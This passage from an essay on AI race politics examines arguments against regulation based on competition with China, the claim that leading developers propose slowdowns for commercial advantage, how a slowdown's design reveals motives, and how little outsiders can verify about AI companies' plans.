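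It is hard to name a finding that would make these speakers accept regulation. They say their country can't risk slowing down if China is close behind, and must protect its lead if China is far behind. As Arbel and Tokson point out, a race with no finish line has no point at which it is safe to stop. The White House Accord is a partial exception, because Trump signed it two weeks after rejecting a slowdown, but it was voluntary and so doesn't count as support for binding rules.

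Chinese officials can make the same argument about the United States, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats the arms-race case against regulation as common to both countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, but that it may feel compelled to try if the race story takes hold. That would repeat the pattern McNamara described in 1967. China could be racing in secret, just as the Soviet Union hid an enormous germ-weapons programme for two decades. But American politicians who rely on that possibility are guessing, much as the CIA guessed about missile sites it couldn't see.

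### Calling for a slowdown while ahead

Developers that ask the whole industry to slow down face the opposite accusation. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) suggests several ways a slowdown could be a "strategic retreat" for the leading companies. It might prevent harsher laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up. Companies that had overspent could focus on profits and would have a respectable excuse if their models stopped improving.

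That last suggestion fits the facts poorly, because METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has been speeding up. The others are plausible. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that Anthropic's June call for the option of a slowdown came days after it filed for a stock market listing. One of the critics, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, doubted that the call was genuine. He also made a version of the replacement claim himself, arguing that a slowdown was impossible because Elon Musk would never agree. Three months later Musk endorsed Amodei's call, at least in words.

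The design of a proposed slowdown is better evidence of a company's motives than the date of the announcement. If every company stops for the same time, the leader keeps its lead. If companies may instead keep training models for three months, but only up to the leader's present level, followers that keep their speed will cut a six-month lead to three months. A leader that proposes such a ceiling is offering to give up part of its lead.

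Amodei's proposals include both kinds. If his 60-to-90-day wait applied only to models that advanced the frontier, followers could catch up while the leader waited. Limits on chip exports would hold Chinese followers back. He has been open about this, writing in September that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

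The leaders can fairly reply that no company will sign an agreement that drops it from first place to third, so any joint slowdown that happens will probably keep the companies in their current order. Rules can benefit the company that proposes them and still protect the public. OpenAI and Anthropic have also paused or delayed work without waiting for an agreement, if only briefly, which a company interested only in freezing the competition would not have done.

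### What outsiders cannot check

American voters in 1960 had no way to count Soviet missiles, and the public today is not much better able to judge AI companies. People can't see the companies' planned release dates, what share of their computing power goes to safety, or most of what their lobbyists tell Congress. The leaked bill changed many people's opinion of Anthropic within days, and they learned of it only because someone gave it to a reporter.

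Some of this would be easy to fix. Embedded evaluators could report whether a company had decided in advance what would make it stop. Congress could require lobbyists to disclose their position on each bill as well as its name.

Until then, companies that publish more about their plans will give critics more failures to find. Anthropic has published gap estimates, risk reports and a policy on competitors, so outsiders can point to where each falls short. A developer that has never said what would make it stop has no such commitment to break. Outsiders should count that silence as a failed test, or companies will learn that it is safer to publish nothing.
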